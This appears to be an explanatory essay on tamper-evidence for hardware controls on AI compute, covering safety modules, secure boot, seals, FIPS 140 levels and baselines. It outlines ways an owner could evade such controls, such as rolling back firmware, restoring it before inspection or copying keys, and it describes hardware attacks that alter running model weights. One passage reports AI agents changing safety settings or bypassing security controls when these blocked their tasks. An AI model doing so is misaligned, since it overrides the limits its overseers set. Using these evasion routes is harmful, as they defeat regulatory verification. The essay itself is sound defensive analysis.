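# Tamper-evidence in safety-critical AI hardware: how a system could reveal that its safety architecture has been altered

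## AI hardware and the safety functions that depend on it

A system is tamper-evident if altering it leaves a trace that a later check can find and the alterer cannot remove. For example, the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle does not prevent anyone from opening the bottle, but it lets a buyer see if someone has. Tamper-evidence matters for artificial intelligence because researchers and legislators want to build some of the controls on powerful AI systems into the hardware that runs them. Much of that hardware is in facilities owned by the companies and states that the controls are meant to restrain, and a control is of little use if the hardware's owner can remove it undetected.

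### Accelerators, servers and firmware

An AI accelerator is a chip designed to do many multiplications and additions at the same time, as large AI models require. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. NVIDIA designs most of those in use and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), though AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have rival designs.

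A server is a computer that works for other computers over a network. An AI server contains several accelerators, an ordinary processor that assigns them work, and network cards that link them to the accelerators in other servers. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of servers in racks, with the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. In NVIDIA's NVL72 system, 72 accelerators are mounted four to a tray and share one fast internal network. The largest models need many servers at once. Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators.

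Firmware is code that runs on a device itself and controls its basic operation, such as how it starts up. Several components of a single accelerator have their own firmware. An administrator can replace a machine's ordinary software in minutes, but firmware is harder to replace where the manufacturer has protected it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware update alone might make existing accelerators stop unless a manufacturer or regulator renews their permission to run. Another update that removed this rule would not change how the chip looks.

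### What belongs to a safety architecture

The safety architecture of an AI system is the hardware, firmware, settings and records that limit, monitor or stop it. Its most obvious part is a limit on use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a cap on the number of accelerators that can work together over fast links, and a lock that stops a chip from working in a prohibited place.

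A licence can serve as an off-switch. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, outlines a "security module" for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. A chip that needed a licence would stop working when the licence expired, without anyone sending it a command.

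A monitor measures the chip's activity, for example by reading its memory, counting its operations or tracking the electrical power it draws. Petrie and Aarne consider power measurements hard to falsify without physical changes. The measurements go into a record of workloads, the jobs that the chips run, such as training a model. The device signs its reports with a secret key. A protective enclosure around the electronics keeps tools and probes out.

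Safety-relevant state is wider, covering everything about a system whose change could weaken the safety architecture, including things that look like housekeeping. For example, a clock doesn't limit anything by itself, but a three-month licence never expires if the chip's clock stops.

### Hashes, signatures, secure boot and roots of trust

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A public formula turns any file into a string of fixed length, and even the smallest change to the file produces an entirely different string. Under the widely used formula SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. An inspector who recorded the hash of the approved firmware can therefore check for changes by comparing 64 characters, without reading the program.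 However, an intruder who can change both the firmware and the recorded hash can make the two match, and the inspector's check will then miss the alteration.

A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a particular key. The signer has two matched numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits both that key and that exact message. Suppose a chip signs the line "ran 20 hours on Tuesday". If somebody later changes 20 to 12, the check fails, and they cannot compute a signature that fits the new line without the private key. A valid signature does not show that the line is true, because a chip with a faulty counter will sign a wrong number. A thief who copies the private key can sign anything, so the keys count as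 part of the safety architecture.

When a device with secure boot starts, a small program already in the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and blocks any firmware without a valid one. This check alone would still allow old firmware, because the manufacturer signed that too. For example, if version 6 had a flaw that let users bypass a usage limit and version 7 fixed it, an owner could reinstall version 6 to avoid the limit. Rollback protection prevents this by allowing a device to run only firmware whose version number exceeds a value in its secure memory. Petrie and Aarne report that physical attacks can still defeat secure boot on devices that lack the right defences.

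The root of trust is the component that makes the first check. All other checks depend on it, and nothing checks it, so its correct working has to be assumed. In secure boot, it is the small program in the chip together with the copy of the manufacturer's public key that the program uses. If someone had swapped that key before delivery, the chip would accept that person's firmware and reject the manufacturer's. The choice of root also determines whom the user has to trust. Intel, AMD and Arm offer trusted execution environments, areas of a processor in which a program runs shielded from the rest of the machine. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI computing, their root of trust lies in the vendor's hardware and not in the cloud company's software. A customer who rents such a machine can rely less on the cloud company's programmers but has to trust the chip vendor.

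### A data centre with safety modules

A hypothetical data centre has 10,000 accelerators, which would fill 2,500 NVL72 trays. Each accelerator has a small safety module, a separate processor with its own firmware, memory and private key. The module enforces a limit on use, such as how much computation one training job may consume. It keeps a signed record of what the accelerator has run, and it can switch the accelerator off. One company owns the building and everything in it. A regulator, whose staff visit only occasionally, relies on the modules to verify that the limit holds.

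No such data centre exists, but there are serious proposals for the module. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a device called a flexHEG. Its "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, as well as some of the chip's internal state. A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If anyone tries to break into the enclosure, a circuit erases the secrets inside, including the private key used to sign the device's claims, and can also permanently disable the AI chip. The design keeps this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

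Thousands of guarantee processors could pool their results to certify that training a certain model took less than a stated amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or any technical detail. Petrie and colleagues have in mind rival states that would be unlikely to open their AI programmes to each other's inspectors. They would also publish the whole design so that each side could look for hidden weaknesses. A flexHEG could just verify claims, or it could also enforce a set of rules. The chip's owner, a group of states, or somebody in between could have the power to change those rules. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months.

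The authors are confident that some version is feasible but acknowledge that it is a long way off. Early systems might have little more physical protection than locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. Even a perfect device could not settle some questions, such as whether a user searching a computer system for weaknesses means to repair or exploit them, because the computation is the same in both cases. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that a version inside the accelerator's own circuitry would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of a manufacturer's work until the new chips had displaced the old ones in frontier AI development. If work had started in April 2025, when they published, that point would have come at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

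Such modules are not in general use, and full on-chip governance is not yet available for most hardware, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). But CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have much of the required functionality. iPhones, for example, use a similar mechanism to block unauthorised applications. Location checks are the most developed, because the United States wants to know whether smugglers are taking accelerators to China. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use the tool. The US Commerce Department uses the records in audits, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect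 American technology’* (2026).

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require location checks. The American semiconductor industry's association has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if location checks are feasible, they would not show whether a chip's limits had been removed.

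Off-switches meet firmer resistance. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, said that the company's GPUs do not have off-switches and should not have them. It called a built-in switch a single point of failure and a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found fundamental flaws. The worry is reasonable, because an intruder who gained control of the off-switches in the example could stop 10,000 accelerators at once. Petrie and Aarne themselves warn that a state might use flexHEG hardware for sabotage. But the objection applies mainly to switches that can be operated remotely, and much less to a module that only keeps records. The same worry also gives the owner of the chips its own reason to want any alteration of the modules to be detectable.

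### Who might alter the modules

An outside attacker, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, may be more interested in stealing a model than in removing its limits. A single compromised device could be enough to copy it. An insider, such as a technician with a grudge or a second employer, has an advantage because they already have a pass to the building and a routine reason to work on open servers.

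The owner might want to run a larger training job than the limit allows. Petrie and Aarne expect a company attempting this to confide in only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to tamper physically with only a small number of devices, which it could report as lost if an inspector asked for them. They also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed, so safeguards should account for larger conspiracies too. A state could have hundreds of specialists work in secret. It may also have helped design or manufacture the hardware, which would have let it plant a weakness before any chips left the factory.

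AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a command line, are a newer addition to the list. A data centre may well give an agent administrative rights to install updates and restart servers. The agent could then change a safety setting because an attacker had given it false instructions, or because the setting blocked its task. NVIDIA (2026) reports that agents have bypassed security controls in recent incidents. The company's Sentry product, which monitors agents from an isolated layer of hardware, is perhaps the closest thing on the market to the imagined safety module.

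A change in the safety hardware may not be the result of tampering. Meta's training run on 16,000 accelerators suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected ones. At that rate, 10,000 accelerators would have about five interruptions a day. Some faults will affect the safety modules. A sensor may fail, or a damaged memory cell may change one character of a record, which changes the record's whole hash. Technicians also routinely open servers and replace parts. Unexplained changes will therefore occur regularly even in an honest data centre, and a dishonest operator could blame tampering on faults or maintenance.

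### When the owner is the suspect

Most computer security is designed to protect the system's owner. A bank defends its servers against thieves, and its own staff look after the locks, cameras and logs. If the owner is also the suspect, those staff are looking after evidence against their employer. In the example, the company decides who enters the building, supplies the camera footage, installs the firmware and replaces broken modules. It can also practise tampering with spare modules for as long as it likes. A household electricity meter poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because it is kept in the home of the person who would gain if it ran slow.

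CNAS observed in 2024 that commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for highly secure AI computing, still counts it as a gap in current accelerators that commercial threat models (the attacks a manufacturer undertakes to resist) exclude physical attacks. The regulator cannot simply take over the building, because the company has trade secrets to protect and legitimate reasons to open its servers.

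In computer science, the prover is the party that holds the hardware and makes a claim about it, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. Here the company is the prover and the regulator is the verifier, and the claim might be that all 10,000 modules are still in the state the regulator approved at installation. Each module can support the claim with an attestation, a signed report on its own state. The roles depend on the claim. A cloud company is the prover when a customer asks whether her data is safe, and two states under a treaty would each be both prover and verifier. Neither term implies guilt. A prover that has not altered its modules needs a convincing check as much as the verifier does, because it has no other way to show that they are unaltered.

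## What tamper-evidence means

A check can convince both the company and the regulator only if they agree beforehand on what would count as a sign of alteration. In *Tamper Evidence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cryptography, Smith (2011) defines the term in its usual engineering sense, as design and production techniques that aim to ensure tampering causes an irreversible physical change, which a later audit can observe. The change has to be irreversible because an intruder could undo a reversible one. The audit is needed because the change may go unnoticed until someone looks for it. A system can therefore meet this definition even if tampering succeeds completely and nobody learns of it for months.

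### Resistance, detection, response and evidence

Smith lists tamper evidence as one of four techniques, alongside tamper resistance, tamper detection and tamper response. In *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a survey from 2000, the IBM engineer Weingart compares a tamper-resistant system to a bank vault, whose thick steel takes time and effort to break through, and a tamper-responding system to a burglar alarm, which senses an intrusion and triggers a defence. A tamper-evident system only shows that someone has tampered with it, through features such as white paint that bleeds red when cut or a brittle cover that cracks when forced.

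Weingart's burglar alarm combines tamper detection and tamper response, which engineers now usually separate. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), an American government standard, defines tamper detection as a device's automatic recognition that someone is trying to break into it. Tamper response is the automatic action that follows, which must at least erase the device's unencrypted keys. Both happen during the attack and depend on working sensors. Tamper evidence is an outward sign that an operator can see afterwards.

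A system can resist tampering without revealing it, or reveal tampering without resisting it. Weingart points out that the owner of a system with resistance alone may never learn of a break-in if the intruder worked neatly and replaced whatever he removed. A child can tear a paper seal, but anyone can see the tear. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, distinguishes a lock, which resists or delays entry, from a seal, which records that entry took place. He considers the "barrier seal", which does both, a compromise that is neither the best lock nor the best seal.

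Official usage is looser. NIST's glossary entry for *protective technologies* describes tamper-evident features as a means of "detecting, delaying, and deterring" attempts on cryptographic equipment. Such features can deter, because a technician who knows that the paint will bleed may leave the module alone. But a seal causes delay only if it also acts as a lock, and a paper seal would add only a second or two per module.

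The techniques work well in layers. Weingart recommends putting a tamper-evident layer over a tamper-resistant or tamper-responding one, so that a regular audit can find the damaged outer layer while the intruder is still working on the inner one. The audits must be frequent relative to the time a breach takes, so inspecting a casing twice a year adds little protection if it can be breached in five days.

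### "Tamper-proof" and the levels of FIPS 140

Marketing departments like to call devices "tamper-proof", but engineers, according to Smith, tend to treat the word as an aspiration. Johnston objects that it implies invincibility, which is unlikely and impossible to prove. Testers can show that an attack works, but if every attack they try fails, they have learned only about those attacks. Johnston adds that a seal nobody could tamper with could not leave evidence of tampering. Weingart doubted that the claim could hold over time. He thought any evaluation would need repeating periodically, and noted that universities were already acquiring the equipment to work on microscopic circuits.

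Engineers therefore try to make any attack take more resources than it could be worth to the attacker. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the current edition of the American standard, sets this goal but warns that a conforming device is not necessarily secure. The goal suits bank equipment better than the safety modules, because NIST had in mind adversaries such as hackers, activists and business competitors. A state that wanted to escape a limit on AI training might think success worth almost any amount of resources.

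The standard's short name is FIPS 140 (FIPS stands for Federal Information Processing Standard). It covers cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that hold keys and encrypt or sign data, and it has four levels. For physical security, the 2001 edition set these requirements, each level adding to the one before:

| Level | Physical protection | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | None in particular |
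| 2 | Coatings or seals that an intruder has to break, or pick-resistant locks | Evidence or resistance |
| 3 | Strong enclosures, and circuits that erase the keys when someone opens a cover or door | Detection and response |
| 4 | A complete envelope that senses penetration from any direction and triggers immediate erasure, with safeguards against abnormal voltage and temperature | Detection and response on all sides |

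The 2019 edition keeps the four levels but takes its technical text from a 2012 international standard. *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019), by the security-testing company atsec, summarises the new Level 2 as tamper evidence plus an opaque covering. The third edition of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), also has four levels. More than 1,000 validated modules are in active use, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day for agencies to put modules certified under the 2001 edition into new systems.

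The levels are unevenly spaced. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, reports that IBM engineers proposed six levels, and that the government adopted the first three and made the sixth its Level 4. This left a "huge gap" between Levels 3 and 4, and experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. Specifying Level 3 for the safety modules would therefore provide much less protection than its position on a four-level scale suggests.

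The levels are also hard to use as a measure of evidence because they mainly measure how well a device protects its owner's secrets. For a bank, a device that wipes its keys during a burglary has done its job. But a company that wants to escape a usage limit might benefit if the safety module stopped working, unless the accelerator stopped working too.

### Four conditions

Tamper-evidence depends on people and records as well as materials. Four conditions must hold: the alteration leaves a trace, whoever made it can't erase or counterfeit that trace, a competent person looks, and that person knows what the unaltered state was. Suppose the regulator coats every module's cover with Weingart's bleeding paint, and a technician wants to change the firmware in module 4,117.

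If he can load the new firmware through a maintenance cable, he leaves no trace, because the paint only reveals interference with the cover. Smith's definition has the same limit because it covers only physical change. The definition in the 2001 standard does too, since it is about attempts to compromise a device's physical security.

If there is no such cable, the technician has to cut through the cover, which makes the paint bleed and leaves a red gash. If he has a tin of the same paint, he can hide the gash by coating the cover again. This fits Johnston's definition of defeating a seal, which is to remove it and then reseal the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without detection. Cutting a seal off does not defeat it, because the next inspector will see that it is missing. By 2000, Weingart knew of several incidents involving fake holographic seals. Counterfeiting is a particular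 concern when the suspect owns the building and can work undisturbed.

Suppose the technician has no paint, so the gash stays. It is useful only if someone looks at it, so Weingart insists on an audit policy that people actually follow. Johnston uses the term "gundecking" for reporting an inspection that was never made. The inspector must also be competent, because one who has never seen the paint bleed may mistake a thin red line for a factory marking. Even an observant guard would be unsuitable if the company paid him, because the inspector must be independent of it.

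Finally, a trained inspector may look closely at module 4,117 and find a flawless white cover. This proves little if she cannot tell whether it is the same cover. The company might have replaced the whole module with a freshly painted copy. Weingart describes a remedy in which the manufacturer heats an aluminium case, usually above 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, and cools it suddenly. A web of shallow cracks forms on the surface, different on every case. An inspector can photograph the cracks at installation and compare them at each visit. The photograph is then the baseline, and she has to keep it where the company cannot swap it. (For firmware and settings, choosing the baseline is harder than taking a photograph.)

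Because all four conditions are necessary, a seal by itself is not tamper-evident in the full sense. Johnston similarly says that a seal's effectiveness depends critically on its "use protocol", meaning all the official and unofficial procedures around it, from buying and storing seals to training inspectors and disposing of used seals.

### Evidence in degrees

None of the conditions holds with certainty, so describing them in terms of probability is more accurate. According to Weingart, physical security aims to make an attack unlikely to succeed and likely to be detected, either during the attack or later.

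For tamper-evidence, one important number is the probability *d* that the regulator notices a real alteration. It is the product of the probabilities that each condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. As an invented example, say that an alteration leaves a trace 95% of the time, that the trace survives an attempt to hide it 90% of the time, that an inspector examines any given module with a probability of 20%, and that she recognises a surviving trace 90% of the time. Then

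*d* = 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15.

The regulator would miss about 85% of alterations even with fairly good paint. Paint that always bled and that nobody could repair would raise *d* only to 0.18, whereas examining twice as many modules would raise it to 0.31.

Such figures apply only to a particular adversary. Paint that reveals tampering by a technician with a screwdriver may not reveal tampering by a government laboratory. An adversary who knows the inspectors' habits will pick the modules they seldom inspect, so an average over all 10,000 can be much too optimistic.

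The other number is the probability *f* of a false alarm, in which the inspector reports an alteration to a module that nobody has altered. An inspector who reported every module she examined as altered would never miss an alteration among them, but her reports would be worthless. The strength of an alarm as evidence is the ratio *d*/*f* for the modules she examines. If she raises the alarm for 90% of the altered modules she examines and 1% of the unaltered ones, an alarm is 90 times as likely for an altered module as for an unaltered one. How rare tampering is also matters to a regulator deciding whether to act, because the rarer it is, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

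Designers usually have to trade missed tampering against false alarms. Weingart mentions polished cases on which any mark counts as an attempted breach. This rule would catch nearly every attack, but it would also flag a scratch from a technician's wristwatch. Sensors have the same problem. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* names temperature as the worst source of trouble for the alarms in security modules. An aircraft hold can be as cold as −40°C, so a device that destroys itself on freezing may not survive delivery. Anderson and his colleagues bought modules on eBay that were no longer working when they arrived.

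### Hard cases

A secret can leak without any change to the device that holds it, because some methods of extracting a key only measure signals that the device gives off. If the company copied a module's private key this way, it could sign false reports on another computer while the module itself still matched the baseline. A definition of tampering based on alteration would not cover this attack, so the designer has to ensure that nobody can read the key without altering something else.

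Military engineers took up this problem after the Walker family sold the US Navy's keys to the Russians for over 20 years. According to *Tamper Resistance*, the aim was to reduce the "street value" of key material to zero. One way was to make a key hard to extract from its carrier. Another was to make the extraction obvious, because an owner who can tell that a key has been copied will stop using it, which leaves the copy worth little to a thief. Paper keys were once carried in "tattle-tale containers" for this reason.

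The company might also undo a change before an inspection. It could install unapproved firmware on Monday, run a forbidden training job and restore the approved version on Friday. An inspector who compares the firmware with the baseline on Saturday will find a perfect match, but she will learn little about what ran earlier in the week. Smith's word "irreversible" is therefore essential. Because the company can restore the firmware, the trace has to be in something it can't restore, such as a broken seal or a counter that only goes up.

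Accidents produce the opposite error, a sign of tampering when nobody has tampered. For example, a technician might drop a tool and tear the seal on a module he had no intention of opening. The 2001 standard defines tamper evidence as an indication "that an attempt has been made", but a seal can tear without any attempt. Once it is torn, anyone can open the module without leaving a further mark, so the regulator can't rely on the seal again until someone has examined the inside of the module and applied a new one. If the regulator accepted accidental tears without such an examination, the company could open the module and claim that the seal had torn by accident.

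Destroying a module is about the most conspicuous form of tampering if the regulator keeps a list of all 10,000, because the company can't hide the gap without a convincing replacement. But a melted module holds no evidence of what was done to it earlier. The company could alter a module, use it and then burn it, and the regulator would know that it was gone but not why. A missing module should therefore count as one whose state the company has failed to prove, even if the fire was an accident.

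When a device erases its key on being opened, the missing key is the trace that the definition requires. This can work better than recording the opening. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence that it was opened until an inspector arrives, and Johnston thinks intruders can too easily hide or erase that evidence, or replace the seal with a fresh counterfeit. He prefers "anti-evidence" seals, which hold information showing that the container is unopened and erase it at the first opening. To conceal the opening, an intruder would have to recreate the erased information.

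One of the Los Alamos prototypes, the Time Trap, displays a code when someone opens the container. The correct code changes over time in a way an intruder can't predict, and opening the container instantly erases all future codes. The parts cost less than $8. The design also catches inspectors who never opened the container, since they can't report the right code.

A missing key is evidence of tampering for the regulator only if the company can't restore it. The early security modules in banks had switches under the lid that cut the power to the key memory, so maintenance crews erased the keys every time they changed the batteries. The bank's custodians then reloaded them, as Anderson's chapter explains. That was sensible for a bank protecting itself. But if the company in the example kept copies of its modules' keys, it could open a module, alter it and reload the key, which would remove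 the evidence.

Some enclosures remove the need to store the key. A foil or coating around the electronics has tiny electrical irregularities from manufacture that even its maker cannot reproduce. Each time the device starts, it measures these irregularities and computes its key from the result. A hole in the enclosure changes the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the old key. This works like the cracked aluminium case, except that nobody needs to compare photographs. A regulator can request a signature from the module remotely, and a damaged module cannot produce a valid one.

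This case combines tamper resistance, response and evidence. While the power is off, there is no stored key to steal, which is a form of resistance. Losing the key is a tamper response that needs no battery or alarm circuit. It is also evidence, because the module can't produce its old signature afterwards. Heat and age also alter the measurements, so the design has to tolerate small differences to avoid false alarms, but if it tolerates too much, a small enough hole won't change the key.

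Whether a trace that nobody ever inspects counts as tamper-evidence depends on what "tamper-evident" describes. A module with a red gash in its paint is tamper-evident as an object, because a check could find the damage, but the arrangement as a whole is not, because nobody checks. The paint may still deter a technician, but only while he believes that an inspector will come. Weingart notes in passing that an intruder may not bother to cover his tracks if the time between audits is too long or the stolen data will soon lose its value.

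### A definition for AI chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One of its proposals relies on secure boot in the AI chips. The paper requires this secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, which it explains as "impractical to discreetly disable or undermine".

This definition depends on what a would-be cheat can do without leaving a trace, whatever form the trace takes. It therefore covers digital as well as physical tampering, which Baker and colleagues explicitly include. It also makes tamper-evidence a matter of degree, because what is impractical for a company may be practical for a state. The word "undermine" covers some cases that a definition based on alteration leaves out. For example, Baker and colleagues want each chip to have a private key that its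 owner can't read or overwrite, at least not without leaving evidence, so copying the key counts as tampering even if every setting stays the same.

The definition also covers devices that never leave a trace: if nobody can disable a protection at all, nobody can disable it discreetly. Johnston would not call such a device tamper-evident. Baker and colleagues do use the word "tamper-proof", but they treat it as a stronger grade of the same thing. A verifier may not mind which kind is used, since either would rule out secret cheating. But the two kinds need different upkeep, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to carry out random inspections unless the chips are also tamper-proof. Because the definition refers only to how impractical cheating is, readers can easily forget that inspectors help make it impractical.

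The most useful addition in Baker and colleagues' definition is the word "disable". On some chips, the owner can turn off secure boot. They count this as tampering, even though the owner would be using the chip as its manufacturer intended, without breaking a seal or installing forged firmware.

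## What counts as an alteration of a safety architecture

An owner may turn off secure boot to cheat a regulator or just to test a new program on a spare machine. Loading an approved update onto a module takes much the same steps as loading unapproved firmware, and both leave the module different from how the regulator last saw it. To treat a change as tampering, the regulator therefore needs a baseline, or record of the approved state, and a rule about which changes are allowed and who may make them.

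Suppose the baseline lists firmware version 7 and an inspector finds version 8. The comparison shows that somebody changed the firmware. Whether the company was allowed to change it depends on the rule on permitted changes. If nobody wrote one, the company and the regulator will have to argue about it afterwards.

A rule for what counts as an alteration has to cover changes between versions and combinations of versions, not just list the approved ones. As the rollback example showed, returning from version 7 to version 6 weakens the module even though both were once approved. A server with eight components, each with three approved firmware versions, can be in 3⁸ = 6,561 states made up entirely of approved parts, and probably nobody has tested more than a few of them. A stricter rule would make deviations easier to recognise, but it could also delay repairs to newly discovered flaws.

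Different parties usually supply the baseline and the rule. In *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the industry body Trusted Computing Group, the manufacturer vouches for each device's identity before shipping it, and the verifier checks the device's signed claims against a policy. In the example, the regulator must control that policy, or the company could approve its own changes.

### The unaltered state of each layer

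Safety-relevant state has at least seven layers. One is the model weights, the numbers (often billions) that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Weights are safety-relevant if a safeguard depends on them, as when a licence covers only a model that has passed certain safety tests.

| Layer | Unaltered state | Changes a rule might permit |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure and wiring | The original covers and seals, with every cable where the approved plan shows it | Opening for repair, with new seals afterwards |
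| Circuits | The layout in the approved design | None after manufacture |
| Firmware | An approved version, identical in every character | Signed updates to newer versions |
| Settings | Approved values, such as "limit on", and a correct clock | Adjustments within a stated range |
| Keys | The private key in the module and nowhere else, and the right public keys for checking signatures | Scheduled replacement |
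| Model weights | The same numbers as in the tested model | New versions that have passed the tests |
| Records | All past entries as the module wrote them, with none missing | New entries at the end |

Firmware is the easiest layer to check, because there is one correct file and a hash can confirm a match. Records cannot have a fixed baseline, because a properly working module continually adds to them. An inspector should be suspicious if a busy accelerator's record has not changed over several days. The approved state for keys requires that no copies exist elsewhere, which inspecting the module alone cannot establish.

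### Stored models and running models

A model in use exists both as a file in storage and as a copy in memory that produces the answers. Checking the file does not detect later changes to the copy. In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, showed that an attacker who compromised the underlying hardware could change a chatbot's answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, CNN).

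The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two cases. In one, altered weights led a model to give a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. According to Eclypsium, such an attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing.

*Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the company's report on an "integrity gap" between the model the operator loaded and the one that is running. According to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), the components that could create this gap include firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input-output devices. A baseline that covered only the safety modules and the model file would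 leave out most of them.

Eclypsium sells products that monitor such infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks this kind of attack. However, 何 reports that two independent hardware-security experts endorsed the research, and NVIDIA took part in it. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the compromise as "outside the visibility of traditional security controls". Although the compromise was a demonstration rather than an incident, it is good evidence that a model's baseline has to apply to the running copy and that checks need to continue after the model starts.

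*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect bit flips, in which an attacker or a fault changes individual ones and zeros in the stored weights. It cites earlier work in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. The proposed monitor compares the model's behavior with a baseline, without reading the weights. Engineers first run the clean model and record statistics on each layer's activity, such as the share of outputs close to zero. Counters in the accelerator later collect the same statistics from the running model, and a small classifier checks for suspicious differences from the baseline.

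The method detected up to 98% of attacks on vision models and between 74% and 95% on language models. Accuracy was 95–98% when the bit flips affected a weight's order of magnitude, but fell to 70–75% when they affected only its finer digits, with false alarms in 10–15% of clean cases. According to the paper, such small changes also do less damage. That is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an attacker who combines many small changes for one purpose. Most of the tested attacks ruined the model's general accuracy, whereas someone trying to corrupt a single kind of medical advice would want the model to work normally otherwise.

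Rahaman and colleagues assume that the firmware configuring the monitor is sound and that the attacker cannot physically probe the chip. They also acknowledge that a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a chip during design or manufacture, could bypass the monitor. These assumptions are reasonable for an owner who fears outside attackers, but a regulator could not rely on them if it suspected the owner.

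The accuracy results also come from software emulation of the counters, not a finished chip, and from a larger classifier than the compact one for which hardware costs were calculated. In tests with small random flips, the false-alarm rate was between 2.9% and 4.2%. At 3%, a single check of 10,000 unaltered accelerators would produce about 300 false alarms.

BARE-AI looks for the effects of a flipped bit, whatever the cause. A random memory error is an alteration in the sense that the present state differs from the baseline, and tamper-evidence can reveal it. The cause is harder to establish, though the location gives a clue. If a module has 8 million bits of memory and its usage limit occupies 64 of them, only one random error in 125,000 will hit the limit. The same advantageous error in three modules would be hard to attribute to chance. A sensible rule would require the company to restore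 the correct value and report the event without waiting for an explanation.

### Updates, switches and spare parts

Some changes weaken a safety architecture without breaking any rule. Suppose the manufacturer signs firmware version 9, which raises the limit on a training job tenfold. Secure boot accepts the update, and rollback protection stops anyone from going back to the stricter version 8. A good record will show when the update was installed and who signed it, but checking the module against its new baseline will reveal no mismatch.

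The regulator could close part of this gap by requiring its own signature on any update that affects the limit. Tamper-evidence could then expose an update without that signature as unauthorised. The second signature would not help if version 9 weakened the limit through a programming mistake that both signatories overlooked.

An optional protection is easier to handle if the baseline includes the settings. If the baseline lists only the firmware, a module with its limit turned off will pass inspection, because the approved firmware allows the limit to be turned off. If the limit was already off at installation and the regulator recorded the settings without noticing, "off" becomes the baseline setting.

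A total ban on switching protections off may be impractical, since technicians sometimes have to test equipment without them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, lets a machine run with a guard removed or a protective device disabled only if, among other things, the control that selects this mode locks out all other modes and permits hazardous functions only in conditions of reduced risk. A safety module could similarly let technicians suspend the limit only while the accelerator's fast links were off, and could record how long the suspension lasted. An inspector could then distinguish a permitted test from a secret training job.

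During maintenance, technicians may replace a module's memory one year, its circuit board the next and its processor the year after, until no original part remains. Whether it is still "the same" module matters less to the regulator than whether each replacement followed the rule. An unbroken series of records, with an approved part at every step, can show this. If one record is missing, the later ones show only what happened after the gap, and somebody has to examine the module afresh.

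The baseline can also drift. Suppose the rule allows each new power sensor to differ by up to 2% from the one it replaces. After 35 replacements that all follow the rule, the readings could be twice what they should be (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2). Comparing each sensor with the original standard would avoid this.

### Rewired clusters and retrained models

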